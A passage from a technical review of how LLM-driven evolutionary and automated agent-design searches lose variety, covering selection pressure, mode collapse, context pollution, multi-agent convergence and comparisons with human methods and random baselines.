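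Zhou and colleagues measured how narrow the searches were by sorting the attempted edits into seven types, such as changes to prompts, memory or the order of steps. Averaged over four robot agents, the most common type made up 60% of attempts for ADAS, 43% for AFlow and 38% for their own method, KDLoop, which keeps a record of the types it has tried. On a question-answering agent, AFlow spent 8 of 19 rounds on different ways of combining answers.

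ADAS had the least variety of the three methods, even though its rule for choosing parents ignores scores. Parent selection therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the comparison uses one run per method and agent, and the methods differ in much more than how they choose parents.

### Long runs and restarts

Running several separate searches can keep one leading candidate from taking over, but each search then gets a smaller share of the budget. Xing, He and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* on three geometry problems: packing 26 circles into a square, spreading out 16 points, and placing 11 points so that no three form a very small triangle. They used small open models and budgets of up to 512 model calls.

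They began with how to divide the budget inside one greedy search. The search runs for *T* rounds and writes *N* variants of the current best program in each, so the budget is *T* × *N*. With *V* as the best score, scaled so that the best published solution scores 1, they fitted the formula

log(1 − *V*) = β₀ + *a* log *T* + *b* log *N* + *c* log *T* log *N*.

The best split between rounds and variants lies at one extreme when *c* is close to zero, and is more balanced when *c* is clearly negative. For the two larger Qwen models, *c* was −0.106 and −0.057 on the point-spreading problem, and within 0.03 of zero on the others. On circle packing, many rounds worked best, though a wide range of splits did almost as well. Xing and colleagues suggest that each problem has one good family of algorithms. If the model rarely proposes that family, writing many variants early raises the chance that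 at least one belongs to it.

They then ran the same search ten times, with the same model and settings and one variant per round. On circle packing, all the runs reached high scores. On the other two problems, several runs stalled at low scores while others reached much higher ones. The stalled runs are therefore cases of premature convergence.

Xing and colleagues' remedy, BaSE, keeps ten runs going and uses a bandit algorithm to decide which run gets the next model call. A bandit algorithm balances options that have worked well against options it has barely tried. They report a 12.3% gain in mean score over the strongest of three existing systems that divide their populations into separate groups, or islands. That figure uses whichever of three bandit rules did best in each case.

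Over eight combinations of model and problem, a single greedy run averages 0.82, ten runs that take turns average 0.84, and ten runs under Thompson sampling, the best bandit rule overall, average 0.89. All of Thompson sampling's advantage over taking turns comes from the small-triangle problem, where its standard errors are around 0.2. Restarts alone therefore gave a small gain, and the benefit of directing more calls to promising runs is plausible but uncertain. Between 5 and 20 parallel runs usually worked best, while 50 left too few calls for each.

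### Sampling broadly instead of keeping the top-ranked

Another approach is to make selection less strict. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) treat the search for hypotheses as a sampling problem, in which better hypotheses should turn up more often but worse ones should still turn up. They argue that early scores only roughly predict how a molecule or equation will do in later, more expensive tests, so a scientist is better off with several different good candidates than with many versions of one.

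The system selects candidate *x* with probability proportional to exp(−β*h*(*x*)), where *h*(*x*) is the candidate's error. A very large β in effect keeps only the top-ranked candidates, and β = 0 ignores the scores. Even a small β soon reduces variety, because selection compounds. After *n* rounds of selection alone, the candidates' shares of the population are proportional to exp(−*n*β*h*(*x*)), so ten rounds at a given β concentrate the population as much as one round at 10β.

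Their system, EvoDiverse, therefore runs two populations, a cold pool with a large β and a hot pool with a small one. It occasionally proposes swapping a candidate between the two pools. The swap always goes ahead if the hot pool's candidate is better. If it is worse, the probability of a swap falls as the gap in quality grows. Good candidates thus move to the cold pool for refinement, while weaker but unusual ones can survive in the hot pool.

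In a search for molecules that act on a particular protein, EvoDiverse ended with about 90 distinct candidates, against about 50 for a standard search that keeps the top-ranked. The average score of its ten best was 0.74, against 0.66. On a second protein, both methods averaged 0.82, and two isolated populations did slightly better, at 0.85. The results for packing 26 circles, with 1,000 evaluations per method, separate variety from its benefits more clearly:

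| Method | Best total radius | Diversity of programs |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two populations, frequent exchange | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two isolated populations | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| Hot and cold pools with swaps | 2.546 | 0.78 |

The isolated populations were almost as varied as EvoDiverse's pools but scored lowest. Their variety helped little because neither population could build on the other's discoveries and each had only half the budget. This fits Xing and colleagues' finding that circle packing benefits from long runs. EvoDiverse also divides its budget between two pools, and Wang and colleagues caution that the number of pools, the gap between their temperatures and the frequency of swaps may need tuning for each task.

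## How the language model that proposes changes narrows the search

Selection only removes designs, so new kinds of design have to come from the mutation operator. In these searches the operator is usually a language model, which makes some proposals far more often than others.

Classical genetic programming, an older method that evolves programs without a language model, mutates a program by replacing a randomly chosen part with a randomly generated one. The result doesn't depend on what programmers usually write, and most of the time it is useless. A language model writes its new version one token at a time, choosing each token according to its probability given the text so far, which includes the instructions, the parent design and anything else in the prompt. It therefore proposes changes that its training and context make likely. This is usually a great advantage. If a coding agent keeps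 running out of time, a model that reads the error will probably suggest a faster method, whereas random edits would mostly break the code.

The drawback is that the search hardly ever tries designs that the model is unlikely to propose. Suppose a search makes 30 proposals, about as many as the longest of the HERO runs. If each proposal were equally likely to be any of 20 kinds of design, a given kind would have a 79% chance of appearing at least once. A kind that the model proposes once in a thousand calls has a 3% chance, however good it would be.

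### Rewriting a program 300 times

In an ordinary search, it is hard to tell whether a lack of variety comes from the model or from selection. Gurkan and colleagues removed selection to see what the model does alone. Their programs steer an agent around a grid and combine a few commands, such as "if" and "while", with four sensor checks, three directions and four actions. At each step, the model received the current program, the list of permitted commands and a one-line instruction to change the program. A checker sent invalid programs back for repair. Any valid program became the next parent, regardless of how well it performed, and the model saw no earlier versions. Each chain of edits ran for 300 steps.

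In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rewrote three starting programs under 50 wordings of the instruction, producing 150 chains of rewrites. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so over 93% of its rewrites returned to a structure that the chain had already visited. The median chain visited about 10 structures, while blind mutation visited about 143 from the same three programs in the same number of steps. The grid language evidently allowed many other structures. The model's lack of memory can't fully explain the repetition either, because blind mutation also has no memory.

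Most chains found nearly all their new programs in the first 50 to 100 steps. In one, the model then spent most of the remaining steps alternating between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues cite similar loops outside programming. Models that repeatedly paraphrase a text often end up switching between two versions. When a system repeatedly described an image and drew a new one from the description, 700 runs ended in 12 generic motifs.

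The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the wordings 30 times each from one starting program:

| Instruction | Average number of programs | Average number of structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
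| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first wording, the model explored about as widely as blind mutation. The other three all ask for small changes, so the model was partly following instructions when it made edits like swapping "left" for "right". But 300 small changes could have added up to a program very different from the starting one, and they didn't. It is also hard to pick a good wording in advance. Only a few of the 50 kept the search exploring, and instructions that mean nearly the same thing sometimes gave very different results.

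The choice of model mattered just as much. Gurkan and colleagues tried seven, each with the same four wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with one structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached 225 structures, well above the average for blind mutation, and kept exploring even under the wordings that made Gemini repeat itself. The two models tested both with and without reasoning explored more with it. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026, so a search using a current model might narrow less.

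The results have other limitations. The seven-model comparison rests on a single chain for each model and wording. The grid language is tiny, and models have seen far more Python in training. Gurkan and colleagues looked only at structure, so some programs they count as repeats may behave differently, and many of the new structures from blind mutation may be worthless. An ordinary search scores its candidates and can return to older parents, which might pull the model out of a loop, but nobody has yet tested how selection and these loops interact.

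### The pull of typical answers

One likely reason for the repetition is preference training, in which developers tune a model on people's judgments of which answers are better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the loss of variety to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. The training then rewards answers for being typical as well as good.

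A short calculation shows what this does. Preference training commonly looks for the probabilities *p*(*y*) that earn the highest average reward *r*(*y*), minus a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model's probabilities *p*₀(*y*). The solution is

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Now suppose that all the answers are equally good, but raters give familiar ones a bonus of α ln *p*₀(*y*). Then

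*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β).

Because the exponent is greater than 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. If the original model proposes three equally good designs 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and α equals β, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. The effective number of designs falls from 2.5 to 1.8, although nobody judged the rarer designs to be worse. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model repeats its most probable answers even though it could give others.

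*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how repetitive current models are. It sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, then compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between two answers from the same model was above 0.8. Raising the temperature to 2, with a filter against very improbable tokens, still left 61% of pairs above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

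The answers are similar partly because they respond to the same question. Comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief are different ideas, but the answers share a topic, a length and a tone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of such pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data. The median was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8, depending on how answers were sorted into ideas. The 61% that Jiang and colleagues found is two to three times as high, so the repetition is real but smaller than it first appeared.

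Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers in two dimensions and seen two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Of 2,150 answers from the original project, 90.2% use the river, only 3.3% use weaving, and the rest use a variety of rare metaphors. Answers from fifteen newer models were somewhat more varied, partly because some models gave a list of suggestions. Of the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this is close to a worst case.

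Their main objection is that nobody has measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. Human writers often choose the river too. That comparison matters a great deal for the worry that models will narrow human culture, but much less for a search. If 85% of the proposals are the same idea, the search uses most of its budget on that idea, however varied people's answers would have been.

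The evidence that preference training is the cause is weaker. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had different models write research proposals and found that the more strongly aligned models produced less variety, with little difference in quality. But those models differ in many other ways. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may resemble each other because they share training data or learned from each other's output. Gurkan and colleagues did not compare any model before and after preference training, so their loops could also come from the code that models saw earlier in training.

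Rewording the request can increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for metaphors on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised one measure of variety, based on how many independent directions the answers' embeddings spread out in, from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, though the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. More answers also became impossible to classify, which makes the count of ideas less reliable. In a search, a prompt that asks for more originality may therefore mostly produce new wording for familiar principles.

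Verbalized sampling (2025) involves asking a model for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then drawing from that list. For example, a prompt might request five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. A list leaves room for answers other than the most typical one, which is usually what a model gives when asked for a single answer. The probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for as many answers as possible. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request scored 92.8% on coverage and verbalized sampling scored 77.6%. With the much smaller Llama 8B, the scores were 92.4% and 89.3%. The benefit may come from generating all the answers in one call, where the model has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them.

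### How past attempts steer new ones

Most of these searches also show the model earlier candidates and their results so that it can learn from them, but the model may then produce more of what it has just read. ExLLM's saved lessons, which in one network run included an instruction to keep to eight nodes, are an extreme case.

*PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which long searches fail. In "context pollution", successes are rare, so failed attempts fill the prompt and the model keeps proposing variations on them. In "mode collapse", the search keeps refining its current ideas and stops looking for different ones. "Weak collaboration" affects searches that run several populations side by side and copy the best over the worst on a fixed schedule. The copying can interrupt a population that is making progress and come too late for one that is stuck.

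Yan and colleagues' main test was to recover the equation that governs an oscillator from data on its motion. The plain version of their search adds a summary of every attempt and its result to the prompt. Outcomes varied widely between runs, and a run that didn't find a good equation early was unlikely to find one later. Yan and colleagues suspect that the accumulating summaries keep the model close to its first ideas. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since a run could also stall because the early programs were hard to improve.

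PACEvolve changes what the model reads. The model first proposes general ideas, such as adding momentum to an optimizer, and compares each with a stored list, merging near-duplicates into one entry. It then chooses an idea and writes code to test it. When an idea has too many tests, the model condenses them into a short summary. When the list grows too long, the model drops the least promising ideas. A separate log keeps the rejected attempts so that the search doesn't repeat them by accident.

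A second mechanism watches for stalls. Let *s*ₜ be the lowest error found by step *t*, and *r* the lowest error possible. An improvement counts by the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

*R*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ − *s*ₜ) / (*s*ₜ₋₁ − *r*).

If *r* is 0, cutting the error from 0.10 to 0.08 gives 0.2, and so does cutting it from 0.010 to 0.008. A step without improvement gives 0. The system keeps a running average,

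*m*ₜ = β*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)*R*ₜ,

where β, which here has nothing to do with preference training, sets how slowly past progress fades. With β = 0.9, for example, 20 steps without improvement bring the average down to 12% of what it was. Once it drops below a threshold, the search jumps back to an earlier state, with a preference for the earliest ones, and erases everything since then from the prompt. If several populations are running, a stalled one may instead borrow from another, most likely from one that has made more progress.

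Each system in the comparison ran ten times for 1,000 steps, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. On average, PACEvolve reached an error of about 10⁻⁵·⁹ with one population and 10⁻⁶·¹ with two. The best of the older language-model systems, OpenEvolve, reached 10⁻⁵·⁴, about five times the error of PACEvolve with two populations.

Yan and colleagues then added the parts to the plain search one at a time. Managing the record improved the average and best runs, but the worst runs still stalled. The pruning removes only ideas with poor results, so when the best idea so far is a dead end, it stays in the prompt and the model keeps returning to it. Backtracking got these runs past the stall but slightly hurt the best runs, which had fewer steps left for refinement. Exchange between populations then raised the average again.

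This is fairly good evidence that the plain record did harm, though only on one kind of problem. It is weaker evidence about variety, because the first change alters how the model comes up with ideas as well as what it reads, and Yan and colleagues measured the equations' error, not how much they differed from each other. A cleaner test would keep the procedure fixed and vary only the record. Pruning the record also can't fully prevent narrowing, because Gurkan and colleagues' chains narrowed without one.

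The result does not necessarily contradict Shah and Kathrotia's report that Meta-Harness stalls without full records, because the two searches handle records differently. The Meta-Harness agent can open the files it needs, often from no more than a few dozen candidates. The plain search that Yan and colleagues started from put a summary of every attempt into the prompt, close to a thousand by the end of a run. A detailed record may well be useful when the model can look up what it needs, even if a long one is not useful when the model has to read it all every time.

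### Discussions between agents

Several agents can also discuss an idea before one of them writes it up, in the hope of exploring a wider range of ideas. Each agent then has the others' messages in its context, and they influence what it writes.

Chen and colleagues studied this with small groups of agents that discussed 20 research topics in machine learning. In most experiments, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 talked for several rounds and then produced a research proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic in each setting and used the Vendi score to measure how varied the 50 proposals were. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied, the score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time.

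Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication speeds up convergence. They compared an ordinary discussion among agents with two alternatives. In the first, taken from research on human groups, the agents write down their ideas independently before seeing anyone else's. These discussions began with clearly more varied ideas. In the second, the agents talk in small groups that change at random every round. Variety recovered partway through these discussions, and the agents kept criticising each other's ideas in later turns, when agents in the ordinary discussion mostly agreed.

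Their own follow-up experiments make the conclusion less secure. They compared independent writing with a discussion in which every agent sees the full conversation from the start. If communication itself were the problem, the open discussion should have given less variety:

| Agents | Open discussion | Independent writing first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as first-year doctoral students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
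| GPT-5.1 as experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

The open discussion did better for the senior researchers on all 20 topics but made no real difference for the students. How a discussion is organised clearly affects its results, but more communication does not always reduce variety.

Chen and colleagues' finding that larger groups of agents are less efficient is also weaker than it looks. They divide the average score by the number of agents, and the result falls from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. But every score describes 50 proposals, however many agents wrote them, so there was little reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the group. The undivided score is more informative. It rose from 3.09 to 3.32, which means four extra agents added about 7% more variety.

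The transcripts of groups with a leader show more directly how one message can steer the rest. In these groups, a senior agent assigned the directions and two collaborators responded. The collaborators' messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening in groups of students without a leader. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, a collaborator began with a phrase of agreement such as "Building on", while openings that disagreed occurred in fewer than 1%. In one session on neuroscience, the leader assigned neuroimaging to one collaborator and its limits to the other. Nobody suggested a different direction, and the final proposal combined neuroimaging with the decision-making research that a collaborator had brought up within that assignment.

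It is less clear whether a leader reduces the variety of the final proposals. Within topics, groups with a leader scored 2.29 for variety and leaderless groups of senior researchers scored 3.09, with a similar gap at lower and higher temperatures. When all topics were pooled, however, the groups with a leader scored higher, at 6.93 against 5.57. Another of Chen and colleagues' comparisons implies that the leaderless groups scored only 1.66 within topics, which would put them below the groups with a leader on that measure too.

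Using different models in one group may help keep the agents from converging. Student groups made up of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and did better on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller experiment with five topics and half as many sessions, the same mixed groups scored 2.64 and showed no advantage.

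## How varied the designs are that these searches return

If selection and the language model both narrow a search, its finished designs should resemble each other. Several groups have compared such designs with one another and with existing human designs. Most found a narrow range, but it is much less clear that this does any harm.

### Agents designed with and without a record of earlier ones

El and colleagues studied what a meta-agent gains from reading its own earlier designs. They ran ADAS and changed only which stored agents the meta-agent read before writing the next one:

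- **Cumulative.** The meta-agent reads every agent so far, as in the original ADAS.
- **Parallel.** It reads only the seven hand-made agents that the archive starts with, so no new design influences another.
- **Evolutionary.** It reads the seven highest-scoring agents so far.

In each run, GPT-4o wrote 30 agents, which ran on GPT-3.5. The agent that scored best on the training questions then answered new ones. The table gives the percentage scores on the new questions, averaged over three runs.

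| Questions | Best hand-made agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| School maths in several languages | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Searches that read all the earlier designs did worse than those that read none, which fits the context pollution that Yan and colleagues describe. But nearly three quarters of that gap comes from the maths questions, and in some settings the spread between runs was almost 8 points. The 0.7-point difference between parallel and evolutionary search is far too small to show that either is better.

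El and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare which training questions the agents got right. The evolutionary agents were generally more alike than the parallel ones, as expected when new designs build on the same few best designs. The cumulative agents were the least alike, but this probably doesn't reflect useful variety, because cosine similarity makes strong agents look alike and weak ones look different.

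A short calculation shows how large this effect is. Suppose two agents answer shares *p* and *q* of *n* questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. They then share about *npq* correct answers, so their similarity is about

*npq* / √(*np* · *nq*) = √(*pq*).

Two unrelated agents that are each right half the time have a similarity of 0.5, and two that are each right 75% of the time have a similarity of 0.75. The best 15 agents of each cumulative run averaged 44.0% on the training questions, compared with 51.2% for parallel runs and 53.1% for evolutionary runs, so the cumulative agents would look more varied even if their errors were no more independent. The parallel and evolutionary agents are much closer in accuracy, so the difference in similarity between those two groups is easier to believe.

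The parallel agents also had the highest coverage. For 95.9% of the training questions, at least one of the 90 agents from the three runs was right, compared with 94.4% for evolutionary and 94.2% for cumulative. The best single agents scored only about 60%, so a system that always picked the right agent for each question could in theory do far better. However, 90 agents will get many questions right by luck. If they guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would almost certainly be right on each question. On the science questions, which have four options, the designed agents still missed 6% to 8% between them, so some of their errors must overlap. But that is only two or three questions, because the training set had just 32 distinct science questions.

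The designed agents also cost more to run than the hand-made ones. On reading comprehension and general knowledge, the best parallel agent became cheaper per correct answer only after about 15,000 questions. On the other two sets, no version recovered its cost.

### Searches that rediscover voting

Self-consistency is a simple way to get better answers from a model by asking it the same question several times, having it reason step by step each time, and taking the most common answer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with six systems that assemble groups of agents automatically, including ADAS and AFlow. The comparison used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the GPT-5 results, in percent.

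| Benchmark | Five samples and a vote | AFlow | ADAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 87 | 84 | 85 |
| Very hard maths | 34 | 33 | 35 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 57 | 39 | 27 |
| Research in a large set of documents | 84 | 76 | 68 |
| Financial reasoning | 57 | 57 | 20 |

Neither search clearly beat the vote on any of the five benchmarks, and AFlow cost roughly two to seven times as much, including the search itself. The comparison favours the vote a little, because each of the vote's scores is the best of several measurements. ADAS also ran for only five to 15 iterations, instead of the usual 30, on every benchmark except science.

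The winning designs were often very simple. Jwalapuram and colleagues read the 14 workflows that AFlow had selected with three of the models. Seven of them ran a single prompt three times and combined the answers, which is self-consistency with fewer samples. Four of those seven scored below the ordinary five-sample vote. But AFlow had only three kinds of building block to choose from in this test (a direct answer, an answer with reasoning, and a step that combines several answers), so it isn't surprising that many workflows ended up as votes.

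ADAS searches a less restricted range of designs, since its meta-agent can write any program. On the science questions, its best designs often appeared early in the search. Designs that included some form of voting averaged 82.2%, about 1.3 points above the overall average, while more specialised ways of coordinating agents added almost nothing. Each design was scored on only 32 validation questions, so its score has a standard error of around 7 points. A high early score could therefore be luck, and the same noise makes real improvements hard to detect later in the search.

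When Hu and colleagues introduced ADAS, they reported steadier progress, with stronger agents appearing gradually on the grid puzzles. Jwalapuram and colleagues learned from Hu's team that those results came from scoring every candidate on the test set and taking the highest score, and they suspect this explains the difference. It would also help to explain why the gains have been hard to reproduce.

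The results on the financial task are the best evidence that the searches missed a better design. Each problem lists stock prices and several investors' trades, and the solver must work out who could reach a profit target first. Jwalapuram and colleagues built their own system for it, in which one model call works out the structure of the question, others look up prices and calculate profits for each investor separately, and ordinary Python code picks the winner. With GPT-5, the system solved 96.5% of the problems and cost only slightly more than the vote. With GPT-4o, it hardly helped, because the model still made too many mistakes looking up prices and calculating.

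A much better kind of design existed, and both searches could in principle have written it. But nobody has shown that they could have found it within their budgets, so this isn't quite a case of premature convergence. ADAS ran for only ten iterations on this task with GPT-5. Jwalapuram and colleagues also wrote the task themselves, so they knew the steps of the solution before they designed a system to carry them out.

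A design can also look more varied than it is. DyLAN, another of the six systems, gives its agents different expert roles, such as physicist, chemist and biologist. With GPT-5, the agents agreed immediately in over 90% of cases. When Jwalapuram and colleagues replaced all the experts with identical assistants, accuracy went from 53.4% to 54.4%.

*AgenticRed* (2026) describes a search for systems that attack other models to expose their weaknesses. It too reports that its meta-agents kept returning to similar designs, and it attributes this to the published research they had learned from.

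### Methods that match human ones

Voting is a very general technique, and a benchmark of short questions may leave little room for other designs. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more open-ended work. The six tasks included recognising bird species, classifying the emotions in a text and forecasting the weather. For each task, an agent had 24 hours on one graphics chip to develop up to ten machine-learning methods, one after another.

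Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code with three models (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2), Codex with GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also tested MLEvolve, a research system that evolves programs, with GPT-5.5. Each agent ran with and without a prepared collection of papers and code, making 72 combinations of agent, task and condition.

To compare the results with human work, they collected 327 entries for human methods and divided the methods for each task into modules. In image recognition, for example, one module might be the pretrained network and another the way of combining several predictions. A method's position in the design space is its list of choices, one per module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules on which they differ, and each agent's method is measured by its distance to the nearest human method. Differences in numerical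 settings or code details don't count.

These human-derived spaces covered 96.8% of the agents' methods. Exact matches with at least one human method made up 45.3%, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in one module. The agents also repeated their own designs. A series of up to ten methods had a median of 3.5 distinct designs, and the five most common designs for a task made up 59.7% of its methods on average.

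The 96.8% figure is less striking than it seems because Yang and colleagues expanded the space whenever an agent made a new choice within an existing module. A method could therefore contain something no human method had and still count as inside, as long as the existing modules could describe it. The share of choices that were new, only 4.7%, is more informative.

How closely the designs resemble human ones also depends on the agent. Only 16.4% of MLEvolve's methods were within one module of a human method, compared with 68.1% to 98.8% for the other agents. Codex used the same model as MLEvolve, so the system around a model can evidently change how far its designs depart from known ones. Departing further did not lead to better results for MLEvolve, which had the worst average rank of the six agents.

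The agents seem to have relied mainly on what their models learned in training. Five of the six could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods for the task in only 2 of 60 combinations. When they had a prepared collection of literature, they opened 5.4% of it. The collection improved the score in 20 of 36 comparisons and lowered it in 15, so not knowing the literature probably wasn't their main problem.

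Reusing known designs was often a sensible choice. In five of the six tasks, the agents' best method differed from a human one by at most one module. None of the 23 methods outside the human-derived spaces ranked in the top quarter for its task. Ten of the 72 combinations matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on emotion classification. In all ten, the best method combined the predictions of several models. In the sixth task, weather forecasting, the best method beat the human record but differed from every human method in at least three modules, so a search that stayed close to known designs would have missed it.

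### Whether people are more inventive

People also reuse each other's methods, so these figures need a human comparison. For *TasteVal*, which provides one, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, eight new research problems in AI. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with a limit of 40 hours of computing on one chip.

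Jaffe and Sherburn then took 540 of the submissions that 18 of the models had chosen as their final ones. A language model with web access searched the literature and sorted each submission into one of four classes:

- **Tuned:** a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of known parts.
- **Modified:** a known part with a changed structure.
- **Invented:** at least one part that does not appear in the literature.

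None of the 540 was an invention, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% were new combinations, 20% were adjustments to settings and 8% were structural changes. New combinations were also the most common class in the models' more efficient runs, while the weaker runs mostly adjusted settings. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model made structural changes in more than 1 in 30 of its submissions.

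So people also normally recombine known parts in this kind of work. The comparison is weaker evidence about variety, because it doesn't show whether one model's 30 submissions were 30 different combinations or the same one many times. The classes also depend on the judgment of a single model, Claude Fable 5.0.

Newer models are getting better at choosing what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to reach a given score, relative to the best expert on each problem. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Newer models also seem to stall less. After 30 of the 40 hours, 21% of GPT-5 runs still improved, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1 runs.

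These problems have quick and reliable scoring, which suits a search. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of them, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *ArchEval v0.5* that four agents could match or beat the starting chip designs when they had a prepared test loop, but rarely discovered useful new mechanisms.

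### When random sampling does as well

If narrowing makes a search miss good solutions, a method that can't narrow in the same way should do better. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two such methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Independent sampling sends the same prompt to a model repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model for the next batch with a few chosen at random from those that ran without errors. Neither method favors high-scoring programs when generating new ones, so an early high scorer can't dominate the search.

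The main baseline for maths problems and optimisation puzzles was ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that already tries to preserve variety. It balances exploration against refinement when choosing parent programs and rejects code that is not novel enough (*ShinkaEvolve*, 2025). For machine-learning competitions, the baseline was AIDE, which was built for them. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models, with equal budgets on each kind of task.

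| Task | Opponent | Independent sampling matched or won | Sequential sampling matched or won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from the AlphaEvolve paper | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation puzzles | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The maths result depends on the set-up. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, a shorter, earlier version of the work by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. The later version ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so individual wins and losses may be due to luck.

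Even so, the simple methods did about as well overall, which suggests that selection neither helps nor hurts much on short, well-defined coding problems. On the competitions, where programs are longer and need repeated improvement, independent sampling was clearly worse than AIDE. The results can't show how much the models' own tendencies limit the search, because all the methods draw their programs from the same family of models. A kind of program that those models almost never write would be missing from every method's results.

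In one of the maths problems, which aims to make a certain bound as small as possible, rewriting the problem lowered the bound more than searching within the original version did. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem by hand to allow a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The people who set up the problem had restricted the class of functions, and more variety within the original version would not have removed that restriction.

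For agent designs, noisy scoring was a bigger obstacle than the choice of search. Gideoni and colleagues used ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling to design agents for a maths competition, with GPT-4.1 nano answering the questions. Each search scored its agents on the 30 questions from 2024, usually asking each question three times. The chosen agents scored over 10 points lower on the 2025 questions, while simple voting dropped only about 5 points and beat all of them. Part of the searches' drop came from picking agents that had scored well by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising agents more often before choosing, independent sampling found one about as good as a ten-way vote.

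Pirazzini and Lange (*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models*, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They searched for faster programs for least squares, the standard method of fitting a line or surface to data. With a budget of 200 programs, they tried one long ShinkaEvolve run, several shorter ones, and 200 independent samples. On one of two tasks, the single long run produced a program 1.15 times as fast as the best independent sample and 1.23 times as fast as the best from two shorter runs. On the other, all the evolutionary versions did about equally well. Because two shorter runs did worse than independent sampling on the first task, much of the difference may be noise.

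The prompt made a larger difference. With a basic starting program and less background information, independent sampling never improved on that program. With a good starting program and more information, it did almost as well as evolutionary search.

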